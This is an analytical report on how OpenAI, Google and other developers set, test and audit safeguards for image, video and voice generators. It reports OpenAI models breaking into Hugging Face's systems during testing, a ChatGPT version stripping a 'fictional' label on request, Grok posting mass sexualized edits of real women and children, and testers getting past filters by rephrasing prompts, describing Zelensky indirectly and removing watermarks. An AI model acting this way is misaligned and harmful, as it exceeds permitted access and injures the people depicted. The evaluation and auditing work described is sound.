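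OpenAI's *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024) describes rare cases in testing where the model unintentionally imitated the user. In one, it burst out "No!" and then continued in a voice similar to the tester's. OpenAI uses a classifier to keep GPT-4o to its preset voices, blocking the output if the speech doesn't match the chosen one. In OpenAI's own tests, the classifier caught every meaningful deviation.

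This is nearly a complete rule, because it has a measured property (the match with the preset), a cut-off inside the classifier, and an automatic safeguard. OpenAI also published the classifier's results, but didn't say how low recall could fall before the company had to withdraw or delay the product.

### The rules for catastrophic risks

OpenAI has much more detailed rules for dangers that could kill thousands of people. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has three "tracked categories", which are biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. OpenAI tracks a capability only if the risk meets five criteria:

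- There is a plausible path from the capability to severe harm.
- Tests can measure the capability.
- The harm would be severe, which OpenAI defines as death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
- The outcome is new, in that nobody could achieve it at the same scale or cost with the tools of 2021.
- The damage would be immediate or impossible to remedy.

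Realism isn't a tracked category in OpenAI's framework. Deepfakes meet some of the criteria, since it is clear how they cause harm, researchers can measure realism, and a victim can't recall a sexual image that strangers have copied. But a single fake will almost never do damage on the required scale, and a skilled editor could already make many convincing fakes in 2021. OpenAI wrote the framework with catastrophes in mind, and sexual deepfakes harm one victim at a time, although someone could argue that they gravely injure thousands of people in total.

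OpenAI describes a High threshold and a more serious Critical one for each tracked category. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives novices (anyone with a basic technical background in the subject) meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, beyond what they could do with the tools of 2021. OpenAI must not release such a model until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders from different teams, reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation. The company's leadership then decides, and a committee of the board oversees the process.

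ChatGPT Images 2.0 has already triggered this rule, because of biological risks rather than deepfakes. OpenAI asked the model for pictures, such as infographics, that might help a novice make biotoxins or other dangerous substances. A bioweapons expert found that a few of the results were accurate enough that they could potentially help. OpenAI therefore applied the safeguards for a model with High capability in biology. It enforced its new biological-risk policy for images on all inputs and outputs, and tested its monitor on 772 images that the policy forbids.

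OpenAI used a different test for ChatGPT Images 2.5. It took questions from its existing tests for language models, told the image model to draw a picture containing its reasoning and final answer, and graded only the answer. Neither of the two new models reached the High threshold in biology or cybersecurity, but OpenAI kept the biological safeguards as a precaution.

That was sensible, because the September result doesn't show that the newer models were less dangerous than the one from April. A model that does badly at answering exam questions inside a picture might still be good at drawing diagrams that a beginner could follow in a laboratory.

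The two image cards therefore contain different kinds of safety rule. For biology, OpenAI described a threshold in advance, tested the models and explained why it applied the safeguards. For realism, it only warned that fakes could be more convincing and listed its protections.

Crossing a threshold in the framework can delay training and require more computing power. In August 2026, soon after other OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face's systems during testing, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in an upcoming model, Astra. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in some training, a hold on its largest planned reinforcement-learning run, and monitoring that uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored. Some of the new rules are very specific. If an alert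 suggests that a model has crossed a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

Even so, the framework left room for interpretation. It requires OpenAI to halt further development of a Critical model until the company has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. OpenAI tightened security and paused many tasks, but continued some of Astra's training and testing under the new controls. Whether this followed the rule depends on whether Astra was Critical and whether the new controls met a Critical standard, and OpenAI judged both. The company also said it would revise the framework and, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), was already doing so.

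### Why persuasion left OpenAI's framework

For a while, OpenAI had a rule of this kind that could have restricted speech models. In the first version of the framework, from December 2023, OpenAI tracked persuasion alongside cybersecurity, weapons and model autonomy. It scored each model low, medium, high or critical in each category, and could release only models that scored medium or below with safeguards in place.

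OpenAI set its thresholds for persuasion before testing GPT-4o. For text, it compared the model's articles and chatbots with articles by professional writers on political topics. The AI was more persuasive in three of twelve comparisons but not overall, which put text just inside the medium risk level. For speech, OpenAI surveyed more than 3,800 people in US states without a close Senate race. The model's audio clips shifted opinions 78% as much as clips made by humans, and its spoken conversations shifted them 65% as much as conversations with a person. OpenAI rated the voice as low risk.

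This rule relied on direct measurements of persuasion, so nobody had to assume that richer media are more dangerous. GPT-4o's voice received a lower rating than its text. A developer that tightened safeguards according to these ratings would have started with text.

OpenAI dropped persuasion from the framework on April 15, 2025, three weeks after it launched photorealistic image generation in ChatGPT. Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) reports that recent models had already reached the medium level. OpenAI removed the low and medium levels at the same time, saying they played no part in how the framework worked in practice.

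OpenAI said that persuasion didn't fit the criteria for severe harm, but didn't say which one it failed. It also argued that many of the problems needed society-wide solutions, and mentioned its work with C2PA and its support for state laws on labelling AI content. According to *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI would from then on deal with persuasion through the Model Spec (its guidelines for how its models should behave), restrictions on using its tools for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse. Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a matter for society and regulators instead of a core risk.

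OpenAI's position has some merit, because an influence campaign depends on fake accounts, distribution and an audience, and OpenAI can learn more about those by watching accounts than by testing a model before release. But a ban on political manipulation applies equally to weak and strong models. The old rule, at least on paper, prohibited releasing a model that was too persuasive, and OpenAI has not replaced it with an equivalent.

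OpenAI has since brought the subject back in a weaker form. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to comply with Californian and European rules on advanced AI, includes "harmful manipulation", such as influence operations and election interference, as a category of risk. OpenAI set out three tiers of capability each for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control over AI, but none for manipulation. It called its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and again preferred to monitor models after release.

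### Does Google's framework cover media models?

Google has a similar document, but it would be hard to use it to restrict a video generator. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) deals with weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and AI that automates AI research or escapes human control. Realism and likeness don't appear in any of its thresholds. The framework applies to "frontier" models, which have broad abilities and come close to or exceed Google's other models in reasoning and in acting independently. A specialised voice cloner wouldn't qualify, however good it was. It's less clear whether the framework covers Gemini Omni Flash, which Google describes as combining Gemini's intelligence with its media models. The model card from May 2026 reports no results under the framework.

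Modality has one small role. Google considers it, along with a model's size, origin and test scores, when deciding whether a new version has changed enough to need another full assessment. Adding video could therefore lead to more testing, but only for weapons, hacking and the other listed risks.

The manipulation threshold comes closest to covering the harms of deepfakes. A model reaches this threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations over the course of its interactions with people, leading to severe harm. This definition fits a chatbot better than a video generator, whose output can reach thousands of people who never use the model. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) describes nine studies by Google DeepMind with more than 10,000 people in Britain, the United States and India. The researchers told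 AI models to manipulate participants' choices about investments, dietary supplements and other matters. Success in one area didn't predict success in another, so a single score for manipulation would be misleading, much like a single score for realism. The team planned to study audio, video and images next.

Google has tested video models for dangerous capabilities that the framework's thresholds don't cover. Google DeepMind rated Veo 2's risks of self-replication, hacking and weapons as low. *Veo*, Google's technical report on Veo 3, describes attempts to make tutorials on hacking skills, viral clips that could raise money, and training material for harmful robots. Testers also checked whether people could pass off Veo 3's videos of missile attacks as real and cause a panic.

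Google found little danger in these areas, partly because Veo 3 wasn't realistic enough. It rendered text badly and made small errors that showed its videos were AI-generated. It also tended to use dramatic camera angles, which made it hard to fake the rough footage that a blackmailer might want. The only ability testers thought worth noting was making "quite good" deepfakes from a photo, but they judged these worse than specialised tools' output and much harder to control, especially the speech.

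Google considered both realism and control, and treated Veo's limits in each as reassuring. Its Responsibility and Safety Council then decided whether to release the model. But nobody wrote down how good the deepfakes would have to be for the decision to change. Google's engineers would want the next version to fix each flaw that Google mentioned. Google could have set a rule that, once testers rated Veo's deepfakes as good as those from specialised tools, it would require consent before animating a photo of a real person.

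Google's restriction on Omni's speech editing, by contrast, has a clear trigger, since users either can or can't change what a person in a video says. But Google named no test for lifting the restriction.

### Matching practices to capability and release

The Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose members include AI companies, news organisations and campaign groups, has tried to write guidance for the whole industry. In October 2023, it published 22 guidelines for deploying foundation models. Which ones apply depends on how capable the model is and how the developer plans to release it.

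The guidance divides models into three levels of capability. The lowest is for specialised models with a narrow purpose and little potential for harm, the middle includes most generators of text, images, audio and video, and the highest is for frontier models that significantly advance the state of the art. The guidance also distinguishes four types of release: open access, hosted or API access, closed deployment inside a developer's own products, and release for research. For frontier models, it recommends starting with restricted access and a staged release before considering open publication.

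Taking the type of release into account is a strength, because a developer that publishes a model's weights loses most of its other safeguards. But the levels of capability are too broad to separate products A, B and C, which probably all belong in the middle level. The top level is also defined as "significantly advancing the state of the art", so a model could drop out of it because a rival released something better, without becoming any safer.

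### How the rules score

The table applies the five-part test to the published rules. It includes OpenAI's 2025 ban on editing photorealistic images of children.

| Rule | Measured property | Threshold | Required safeguard | Standard for adequacy | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, realism of image models | Named but not measured | None | General filters and provenance signals | None | Not stated |
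| OpenAI, edits to children's photos | Classifier's label for the upload | "Photorealistic child", including unclear cases | Refuse the edit | No stated minimum | Classifier |
| OpenAI, GPT-4o voices | Match with the preset voice | Classifier's cut-off | Block the output | Results published, no minimum | Classifier |
| Google, speech editing in Omni | Whether the edit changes speech | Any change | Withhold the feature | No condition for lifting it | Not stated |
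| Google, Veo 3 deepfakes | Quality and control, described in words | None | None tied to the finding | None | Responsibility and Safety Council |
| OpenAI, biology | Help given to a novice | High or Critical, described in words | Security and misuse safeguards | "Sufficiently minimize" the risk | Leadership, on the Safety Advisory Group's advice |
| Google, manipulation | Change in beliefs and behavior | One exploratory level | Security and deployment measures | "Acceptable" remaining risk | An unnamed "governance function" |
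| Partnership on AI | Capability, described in words | Three broad levels | List of practices | No general minimum | Developer |

The developers' most specific media rules apply to a single picture or stretch of speech, and software can enforce them. Their vaguest rules are about how realistic a model's output is overall, the property that is supposed to justify stricter safeguards.

None of the rules clearly defines what makes a safeguard adequate, even for catastrophic risks. OpenAI tells its staff to choose a measure for each safeguard and a level it must reach, but its framework doesn't set those levels, and its examples of safeguards are only illustrative. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues that because OpenAI doesn't state how much assurance it requires, the framework "isn't much of a commitment". Google's framework has the same weakness. Another commentary,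 *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, considers the latest version an improvement, but calls its section on governance thin and says it still relies on the company's internal judgement.

### The case for judgement, and its cost

Both companies rely on judgement deliberately. OpenAI bases its decisions on test results and a "holistic judgment" of all the evidence, including how reliable the tests were. Google acknowledges that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis" because the science is still developing. This reliance on judgement is reasonable because testers may fail to find the prompt that brings out a model's full ability, so OpenAI treats each test result as a minimum estimate of what the model can do. Staff who relied on a fixed threshold might also ignore a danger that the test wasn't designed to find.

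A fixed threshold for realism would also be easy to game. A developer could submit clips with a slight flicker that viewers soon learned to recognise, then remove the flicker after the test. Someone using judgement instead would notice that the flicker was easy to remove.

OpenAI has sometimes used its judgement to be stricter than its thresholds required. It kept the biological safeguards on Images 2.5 after the models had scored below the High level, and it restricted work on Astra when the evidence of Critical capability was still preliminary. But in both cases staff were judging how much doubt to tolerate about whether a model had reached a written threshold, and OpenAI has no such threshold for realism.

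When a developer doesn't say in advance what would justify relaxing a safeguard, outsiders can't tell a considered exception from a broken promise. OpenAI gave reasons when it ended its block on public figures in 2025, but it hadn't said beforehand what would justify the change. It did publish its two conditions for voice cloning in 2024, so critics can check its custom voice service against them and ask why the service's guide doesn't mention a no-go list.

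Developers' discretion also lets competition influence their safeguards. Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI may lower its requirements if another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. Google DeepMind similarly considers whether other public models have the same abilities and weaker protections.

But OpenAI attached conditions to that exception. It must confirm that the other developer has done this, announce the change, judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. Developers could handle likeness similarly by publishing a minimum set of safeguards with measurable standards. Staff could add to it whenever they were worried, but could relax it only with a public explanation and test results. Under such a rule, before OpenAI let Sora users animate photos of their friends in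 March 2026, it would have had to show how often its filters and the new attestation stopped people who didn't have permission.

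## Can outsiders check that the safeguards work?

Anyone can look for fakes that got past a generator's filters, but only the developer can count the ones the filters stopped. Outsiders therefore have to rely on the developer's test results or test the finished product themselves. OpenAI has published detailed results for its latest image models and some for Sora 2. Google published no safety figures when it launched Gemini Omni Flash.

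### Two ways to score a filter

For its April 2026 card on ChatGPT Images 2.0, OpenAI wrote prompts intended to produce forbidden pictures and let the model respond. An AI grader judged each picture ten times, and OpenAI used the consensus to decide whether the picture broke policy. OpenAI then checked which violating pictures its filters would have caught, from either the prompt or the picture.

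| Result | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---:|---:|
| Pictures generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Broke policy | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Violations caught by the prompt filter | 529 (77.2%) | 222 (47.8%) |
| Violations caught by the image filter | 598 (87.3%) | 357 (76.9%) |
| Violations caught by at least one filter (recall) | 658 (96.1%) | 406 (87.5%) |
| Violations missed by both | 27 | 58 |
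| All pictures that were harmless or caught | 99.1% | 99.2% |

The filters missed about one violating picture in 25 in standard mode and one in eight in thinking mode. Yet the share of pictures that were unsafe and undetected was almost the same, at 0.87% in standard mode and 0.84% in thinking mode. The model made far fewer violating pictures in thinking mode because OpenAI had trained it to turn a forbidden request into a harmless picture. On the first run, it made so few that OpenAI had to repeat the prompts to measure the filters' recall properly.

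The 99% figure alone does not show how much thinking mode depends on that training. If users found a way around it and the model broke policy as often as in standard mode (22.0% of pictures), filters that missed 12.5% of violations would let through 22.0% × 12.5%, or about 2.8% of all pictures. That is more than three times as many as in the test. A reader who saw only the recall would wrongly conclude that thinking mode already let through more.

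Recall may be lower in thinking mode because the remaining violations are subtler. Blatant requests are probably the easiest for the model to recognize and make harmless, so the filters are left with borderline cases.

Both figures depend on the grader. In standard mode it labelled 2,427 pictures harmless. If 2% of those labels were wrong and the filters missed the same pictures, there would be about 49 more misses, recall would fall from 96.1% to 89.6%, and the share of unsafe pictures would rise to 2.4%. Shared mistakes are quite possible, since the grader and the image filter are both AI models applying OpenAI's policies. An outsider would have to see the pictures to find out how common such mistakes are.

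### Comparing one release with the next

In September, OpenAI retested Images 2.0 as a baseline for the two new models in ChatGPT Images 2.5. This time, 1.64% of prompts led to an unsafe picture that the filters missed, nearly twice the share in April. The increase doesn't necessarily mean the product became less safe. Harder prompts could explain it, and so could a different mix of subjects, because the September failure rate ranged from 0.36% for hate to 2.56% for extremism. OpenAI doesn't explain the increase, so readers can't compare the two cards to see how safety changed over the year.

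Comparisons within the September test are fairer because OpenAI gave all three models the same prompts. The unsafe share was 1.09% for Sunburst and 1.41% for Flare, the two new models. Neither differed significantly from the 1.64% for Images 2.0. The statistically significant improvement was in how often the models produced a harmless picture in the first place (77.0% for Sunburst, up from 75.2%).

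Small failure rates are hard to compare because the comparison takes many prompts. If each model got its own random set, a tester would need about 7,000 prompts per model for an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the failure rate from 1.64% to 1.09%. Using the same prompts for both models would reduce that number, but it would still be more than a thousand.

OpenAI didn't publish the number of prompts, but readers can infer it from the percentages in some categories. All the figures for extremism fit a sample of 39 prompts, with one unsafe picture from Images 2.0 and none from either new model, though a multiple of 39 would fit too. If the sample was 39, the new models' score of 0% is weak evidence, since a true failure rate of up to about 7% remains plausible (0.926³⁹ ≈ 0.05).

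The same arithmetic suggests that the sexual category had 193 prompts. Sunburst's unsafe rate there was a quarter of Images 2.0's (0.52% against 2.07%), but that would be one unsafe picture against four.

OpenAI also gave no separate result for more convincing deepfakes of real people, the risk it put first in both cards. It counted "fabricated or compromising depictions of real people" under "other", together with religious satire, attempts to trick the filters and several other things. In that category, 1.64% of prompts produced an unsafe picture from Sunburst and 2.08% from Images 2.0. Nobody can tell from these figures whether the filters for deepfakes got better, got worse or stayed the same as the pictures became more realistic.

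### Filters for video

OpenAI tested Sora 2's filters on thousands of prompts in 2025. It generated the videos with a "helpful-only" version of the model, which tries to fulfil every request, so that the test would include many violating videos. The share of these that the filters caught ranged from 95.1% for violence and gore to 99.7% for self-harm. For sexual content, the filters missed about 4% of violating videos in general but only 1.6% of those that used someone's likeness, which fits OpenAI's policy of protecting real people more strictly.

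OpenAI also measured how often Sora's filters blocked harmless videos, a measure its two image cards leave out. The rate was between 0.9% and 5.4%, depending on the category. The rate matters because a developer could reach 100% recall by blocking everything.

OpenAI gave no sample sizes for Sora 2 and no estimate of how often prompts led to unsafe videos that got past the filters. Sora 2's recall figures look similar to the 96.1% for Images 2.0 in standard mode, but the prompts, policies and graders were different. The published results therefore can't show whether OpenAI's filters were stricter for video than for still images.

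Google DeepMind's May 2026 model card for Gemini Omni Flash lists several kinds of safety test, including automated attacks and attempts by specialist teams to get around the safeguards, but gives no recall, failure rate or number of prompts for any of them. Google promised to publish test results when it offered the model to outside developers, and Google Cloud's *Gemini Omni Flash Preview* shows that it has since begun offering the model. But the promised results concern abilities such as making video from text or editing video, so they would not help people measure how good the model's filters are.

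### Testing with an ordinary account

Outsiders usually have to test safeguards by asking a product for something harmful and seeing what it produces. In *OpenAI's Sora*, Rubinson and Chomnalez (2025) did this for NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources. They took 20 recent false claims from NewsGuard's database and asked Sora 2 for a video of each. They left out claims about named officials, because OpenAI already had a rule against depicting them. If Sora refused, they rephrased the request up to twice.

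Sora produced videos for 11 of the claims on the first attempt and for 16 after further attempts. One video showed a Moldovan election official destroying ballots, and another showed a Coca-Cola spokesperson withdrawing the company's sponsorship of the Super Bowl, though the company isn't a sponsor. Most of the videos looked like news broadcasts.

With only 20 claims, the 95% confidence interval around that 80% runs from 56% to 94%. Even 56% seems incompatible with filters that catch at least 95% of violations, but the two tests measured different things. OpenAI reported recall for "violative political persuasion" but had no category for false news, and a fake announcement by Coca-Cola may not have counted as a violation in any category it tested. OpenAI's spokesperson told NewsGuard that the company prohibits misleading people through impersonation, scams or fraud. The Sora 2 card contains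 no figures on how well the filters enforce that rule.

Outsiders also have trouble repeating their own tests. On October 10, Rubinson and Chomnalez generated a lookalike of President Zelensky by describing him indirectly. They failed when they tried again on October 15 and 16 using several accounts. OpenAI may have fixed the filter, or the first result may have been luck, and someone with an ordinary account can't tell which.

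NewsGuard's tests of image generators have found some even higher rates. In *Google’s New AI Image Generator Is a Misinformation Superspreader*, Chomnalez and Rubinson (2025) got pictures for all 30 false claims they gave to Google's Nano Banana Pro, less than two weeks after its release. An earlier NewsGuard test of three generators with 20 claims produced 16 false images from Grok, 9 from Midjourney and only 2 from OpenAI's DALL-E. In October 2026, NewsGuard's *Le nouveau générateur d’images d’OpenAI produit des images relayant des infox* (2026) reported that OpenAI's new image generator produced images for 80% of false claims about candidates in the US midterm elections.

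The rise from 10% to 80% in NewsGuard's results is evidence that people can get harmful pictures more easily, but it can't show whether the filters are failing or OpenAI is allowing more. NewsGuard tested different claims each time. Since DALL·E 3, OpenAI had also ended its block on public figures, so some requests that its filters once had to stop may no longer break a rule.

OpenAI's own figure was far lower, with 0.35% of political prompts leading to an unsafe picture from Sunburst. The filters blocked another 9.2%, and the grader rated the remaining 90.4% harmless. OpenAI and NewsGuard could both have counted correctly but disagreed about which pictures of candidates are harmful. An independent auditor would therefore need to know OpenAI's policy and how the grader applied it, as well as the percentages.

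### The same prompts, across products and over time

Tests are much more informative when several products get the same prompts. In late 2025, the Tow Center, a journalism research institute at Columbia University, asked six image and video generators to show 15 public figures at a protest. According to Columbia Journalism Review's *Cuomo Deepfaked Himself You Can Too*, Grok had almost no restrictions, Sora was highly restricted, and ChatGPT's 4o image generator allowed about half the figures.

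This test supports OpenAI's claim that it restricted video more than still images. ChatGPT and Sora received the same requests, so easier prompts can't explain the difference between them. But the test covered only one kind of scene.

Researchers can also repeat the same prompts after a product changes. Greene et al. (2025) audited how image generators moderated requests about politicians during the 2024 US campaign, and tracked the generators' responses over time. For the 2026 midterms, the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University, tested popular chatbots and image generators between February and August, and ran its image prompts again in October.

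Lawrence Norden of the Brennan Center explained the method in Hendrix (2026), *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms*. The team first asked chatbots for 100 prompts that would produce fake evidence for well-known election conspiracy theories. Most chatbots refused to write them, but Grok complied. The team then gave the prompts to other tools, all of which produced at least some deceptive material.

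*Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever* (Ahmed and Doyle, 2026) reports that in October only one of the six companies, OpenAI, had made real improvements. ChatGPT had occasionally made realistic fakes in the first round, but it now consistently answered the election fraud prompts with cartoons, according to *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026). Safeguards at Google and Meta had weakened. Gemini no longer put a visible watermark on its pictures, and Meta AI made a fake executive order on postal voting that it had refused to make in April, though it garbled some of the text.

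OpenAI's change made the output less realistic instead of blocking the request. A cartoon of somebody stuffing a ballot box can still insult election workers, but it's useless as fake evidence. OpenAI had released a more realistic image model in September, so here it tightened a safeguard as realism increased. But the change applied to one subject, and NewsGuard's test the same month suggests that false pictures of candidates remained easy to get.

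The Brennan Center also found weaknesses that testing one product at a time would miss. In the first round, ChatGPT's slower version refused to make a realistic fake memo from the Department of Homeland Security and offered one marked as fictional. The faster version then removed the marking on request. OpenAI had closed this gap by October. In another case, a tool from the video company Runway made a requested scene harmless by replacing the ballots with ordinary mail, but Gemini put the ballots back. Each company could report that its own product made only part of the fake.

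Outsiders can test other safeguards in much the same way, as the nonprofit Consumer Reports did with the consent checks of voice-cloning services.

### Can people find and read the marks?

Provenance signals should be easier to check than filters, because developers add them for other people to find. The right tool can quickly show where a video came from. Lead Stories relied on OpenAI's public checking tool to fact-check a video of a police officer freeing a bear cub from a concrete barrier (*FAKE Video Shows Officer Helping Mother Bear Free Her Stuck Cub*, 2026). The tool found a SynthID watermark, which indicated that the video came from OpenAI's products.

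Many people will ask a chatbot whether a video is AI-made, and chatbots are bad at recognizing AI videos. Chomnalez and Marchl (2026) gave three chatbots Sora videos without the visible watermark. Grok failed to identify the videos as AI-made 95% of the time, ChatGPT 92.5% and Gemini 78%. OpenAI develops both ChatGPT and Sora.

Ahmed (2026), in *Chatbots Still Bad at Spotting AI-Generated Images Despite New Law*, found that most chatbots weren't looking for the hidden marks that California's transparency law requires. Norden points out that the law also doesn't require one company's tool to read another company's marks, so someone with a suspicious picture may need to guess which company made it or try one checker after another.

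Visible watermarks have different problems. Rubinson and Chomnalez removed Sora's within minutes, with only minor blurring. They also identified three Sora videos that got millions of views on X, Instagram and TikTok with the watermark still on them. The videos seemed to show police pepper-spraying protesters, and many users apparently believed them. People either didn't notice the watermark or didn't know what it meant.

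Hidden watermarks can fail too. In *On the Robustness of Watermarking for Autoregressive Image Generation* (2026), Müller, Lukovnikov and colleagues tested four schemes for one common type of image generator and concluded that such watermarks may not be reliable enough for filtering out AI-made pictures. SynthID was not among the four, so outsiders need separate evidence of how reliable it is.

These failures compound. As a hypothetical example, suppose 80% of fakes start with a hidden watermark, half of those watermarks survive posting, and the platform labels half of the fakes that still have one. Only 20% of all the fakes would then reach viewers with a label. An auditor therefore can't judge the system just by counting how many generators add watermarks. The auditor also has to post watermarked files on each platform, download them, run the official checker, and see whether an ordinary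 viewer gets a label. Auditors can do all of this without the developer's cooperation.

### What an auditor would need

Filters are much harder to audit from outside. An auditor may want to know whether a developer strengthened its filters enough to keep up with a better model, but the public product always combines the current model with the current filters, so the auditor can't see what each contributed. To separate their effects, the auditor has to give the same prompts to three combinations of model and filters, as in this invented example with 1,000 prompts.

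| Model | Filters | Violating pictures | Recall | Unsafe pictures shown |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Old | Old | 200 | 95% | 10 |
| New | Old | 300 | 90% | 30 |
| New | New | 300 | 96% | 12 |

The developer improved its filters considerably, since the new ones let through 12 unsafe pictures from the new model and the old ones would have let through 30. But the improvement didn't fully offset the change in the model, so someone who tested only the public product before and after the release would see unsafe pictures rise from 10 to 12, and might accuse the developer of weakening its filters. The 12 pictures might also be more convincing than the earlier 10, so the auditor should measure their realism too.

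An audit like this would require:

- The old model and its filters, after the public has moved on to the new ones. OpenAI could still run Images 2.0 in September for its own comparison.
- The model's output before filtering, or a helpful-only version like the one OpenAI used for Sora 2. Without it, the auditor can't measure recall.
- The full policy, the grader's instructions, and a sample of the pictures it judged.
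- Permission to send thousands of forbidden prompts. OpenAI looks for patterns of misuse, and an ordinary account might not last long enough to finish the test.
- Figures from real use. OpenAI rejected more than 250,000 requests for pictures of the major-party candidates in the month before the 2024 election, a number that Greene et al. cite. Without knowing how many similar requests succeeded, nobody outside OpenAI can turn it into a failure rate.
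- The right to publish bad results.

NewsGuard, the Brennan Center and the Tow Center tested the products available to customers, and none reported having this kind of access. Norden told Hendrix that AI companies had not consulted the Brennan Center before its study. The center contacted the major companies when it published the results, and every company that had replied by August was willing to talk.

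OpenAI came closer to an outside check with Sora 2. It recruited outside testers from its Red Team Network, who tried to upload forbidden material, trick the filters and get around the product's other safeguards. OpenAI used what they learned to adjust its filters and blocklists. But it chose the testers and published only a short description of their work, with no separate results. It doesn't mention giving them the previous model for comparison. Google used specialists from outside the team that developed Omni, but it doesn't say whether any came from outside the company.

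Restrictions on features are far easier for outsiders to verify than filters. In October 2025, anyone with an account could test whether Sora accepted photos of people, and one successful upload would have shown that OpenAI's ban on them had failed. Checking a filter takes hundreds or thousands of attempts, and the result depends on who wrote the prompts and who graded the outputs. When OpenAI replaced the ban with attestation and stricter filters in March 2026, it also made Sora's safeguards much harder for outsiders to check.

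## Are similar models held to similar rules?

Companies with similar products often have different safeguards, which suggests that developers don't choose safeguards just by what their models can do. In 2025 and 2026, how well a stranger's voice or photo was protected depended mostly on which company's product someone used. With the chatbot Grok, it also depended on whether they opened it on the social network X or on Grok's own website.

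### Six voice-cloning services

In early 2025 the nonprofit Consumer Reports tried to clone an employee's voice from existing recordings, using products from six companies. Its *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* concluded that four of the companies failed to take basic steps against unauthorized cloning. The four were ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo, according to IT Brew's *Popular AI voice cloning softwares lack proper safeguards against misuse* (2025). They only required users to tick a box, or make a similar statement, confirming that they had the legal right to clone the voice.

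The other two companies added a technical step. Resemble AI required a live recording instead of an upload, and Descript required a recorded consent statement. The testers got past Resemble AI's check easily. Descript's could also be defeated, but NBC Miami described it as the only one of the six safeguards that was even somewhat effective.

Consumer Reports compared the companies' safeguards but not the quality of their voice clones. Gradient Flow's *The Rise of Voice Cloning* notes that the study tested few products, relied partly on what the companies said, and didn't get replies from all of them. Still, all six companies sold the same basic ability to American customers, so it's hard to see how capability or the law could explain why one required a recording and another only a ticked box. Grace Gedye, who wrote the study, told Claburn that some of these products may already break consumer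 protection law.

The Consumer Federation of America's *Draft Complaint* (2026) reports that Speechify has since added a prompt to read a script aloud before ticking the usual box. UCLA law students prepared the complaint for the Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general. The federation alleges that neither step shows that the speaker agreed, and that the prompt misleads honest customers into thinking Speechify has a real consent check. The federation also tested the product by cloning Joe Biden's voice from a speech and making the clone repeat the message of the fake call that New Hampshire voters received in January 2024. Also in 2024, OpenAI recommended a no-go list of prominent voices, which is meant to prevent this kind of cloning.

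Speechify charges more for its more realistic products but doesn't otherwise treat them differently. Its free plan has ten robotic-sounding voices, while its $29-a-month plan has more than 1,000 natural ones. Cloning in Speechify Studio, which makes higher-quality files, starts at $19 a month. The complaint describes no stronger consent check for Studio, so customers apparently don't need more proof of consent to make a better clone.

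OpenAI's custom voice service works from samples of about the same length as Speechify's, but it also requires a matching consent recording. This check protects people whose voices are online only if the impostor uses OpenAI's service.

### Grok's image editing

Grok is the chatbot of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which also owns X. Users on X can reply to somebody's photo and ask Grok's account to change it, and the account posts the result publicly.

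Grok's new image-editing feature launched on December 29, 2025. Two days later, Elon Musk posted a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini, and many users began asking Grok to undress women and children in photos. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, report that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the nine days from December 31, up from 311,762 in the previous nine days.

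The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit that studies online abuse, estimated that Grok made about 3 million sexualized images in the feature's first 11 days. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, CCDH drew a random sample of 20,000 from the roughly 4.6 million images Grok had made. With the help of an AI tool, it classified 12,995 of the sample as sexualized, then applied that share to the total. The sample included 101 sexualized images of children, which gives an estimate of about 23,000 in total.

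Because the sample is so large, sampling error could move the overall estimate by only about 30,000 images either way, and the 95% interval for images of children runs from about 19,000 to 28,000. The definition of "sexualized" affects the estimate much more. The CCDH counted photorealistic images of people in underwear or swimwear as sexualized, and it didn't look at the prompts. As Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* points out, the total therefore mixes altered photos of real people with pictures that Grok invented from text. Conger and colleagues ran two AI models on 525,000 images, checked some by hand, and arrived at a more cautious estimate of 1.8 million sexualized images of women over nine days.

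Greater realism is unlikely to explain a fourteenfold increase within days. AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026) examined 20,000 Grok images from December 25 to January 1, most of which predate the peak, and found that 53% already showed people in minimal attire. The number of such pictures then grew more than their share, after users could edit a stranger's photo by typing a few words and Musk had advertised the results. In the formula for added harm, this is an increase in attempts.

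Simple requests worked on Grok, so users didn't have to trick it either. *Grok'd*, by the investigative nonprofit CIR, examined 1,625 requests for abusive images from a single hour on January 7. More than half used similar or repeated wording that served only to undress or degrade someone, so a basic prompt filter could have caught many of them. CIR observed that ChatGPT and Google's Nano Banana, which had such filters, were "far less visibly abused at scale". Those products don't publish their users' pictures, so private abuse would be harder to count. But the Tow Center's test in late 2025 found Grok far more permissive than ChatGPT about public figures, which suggests the difference was real.

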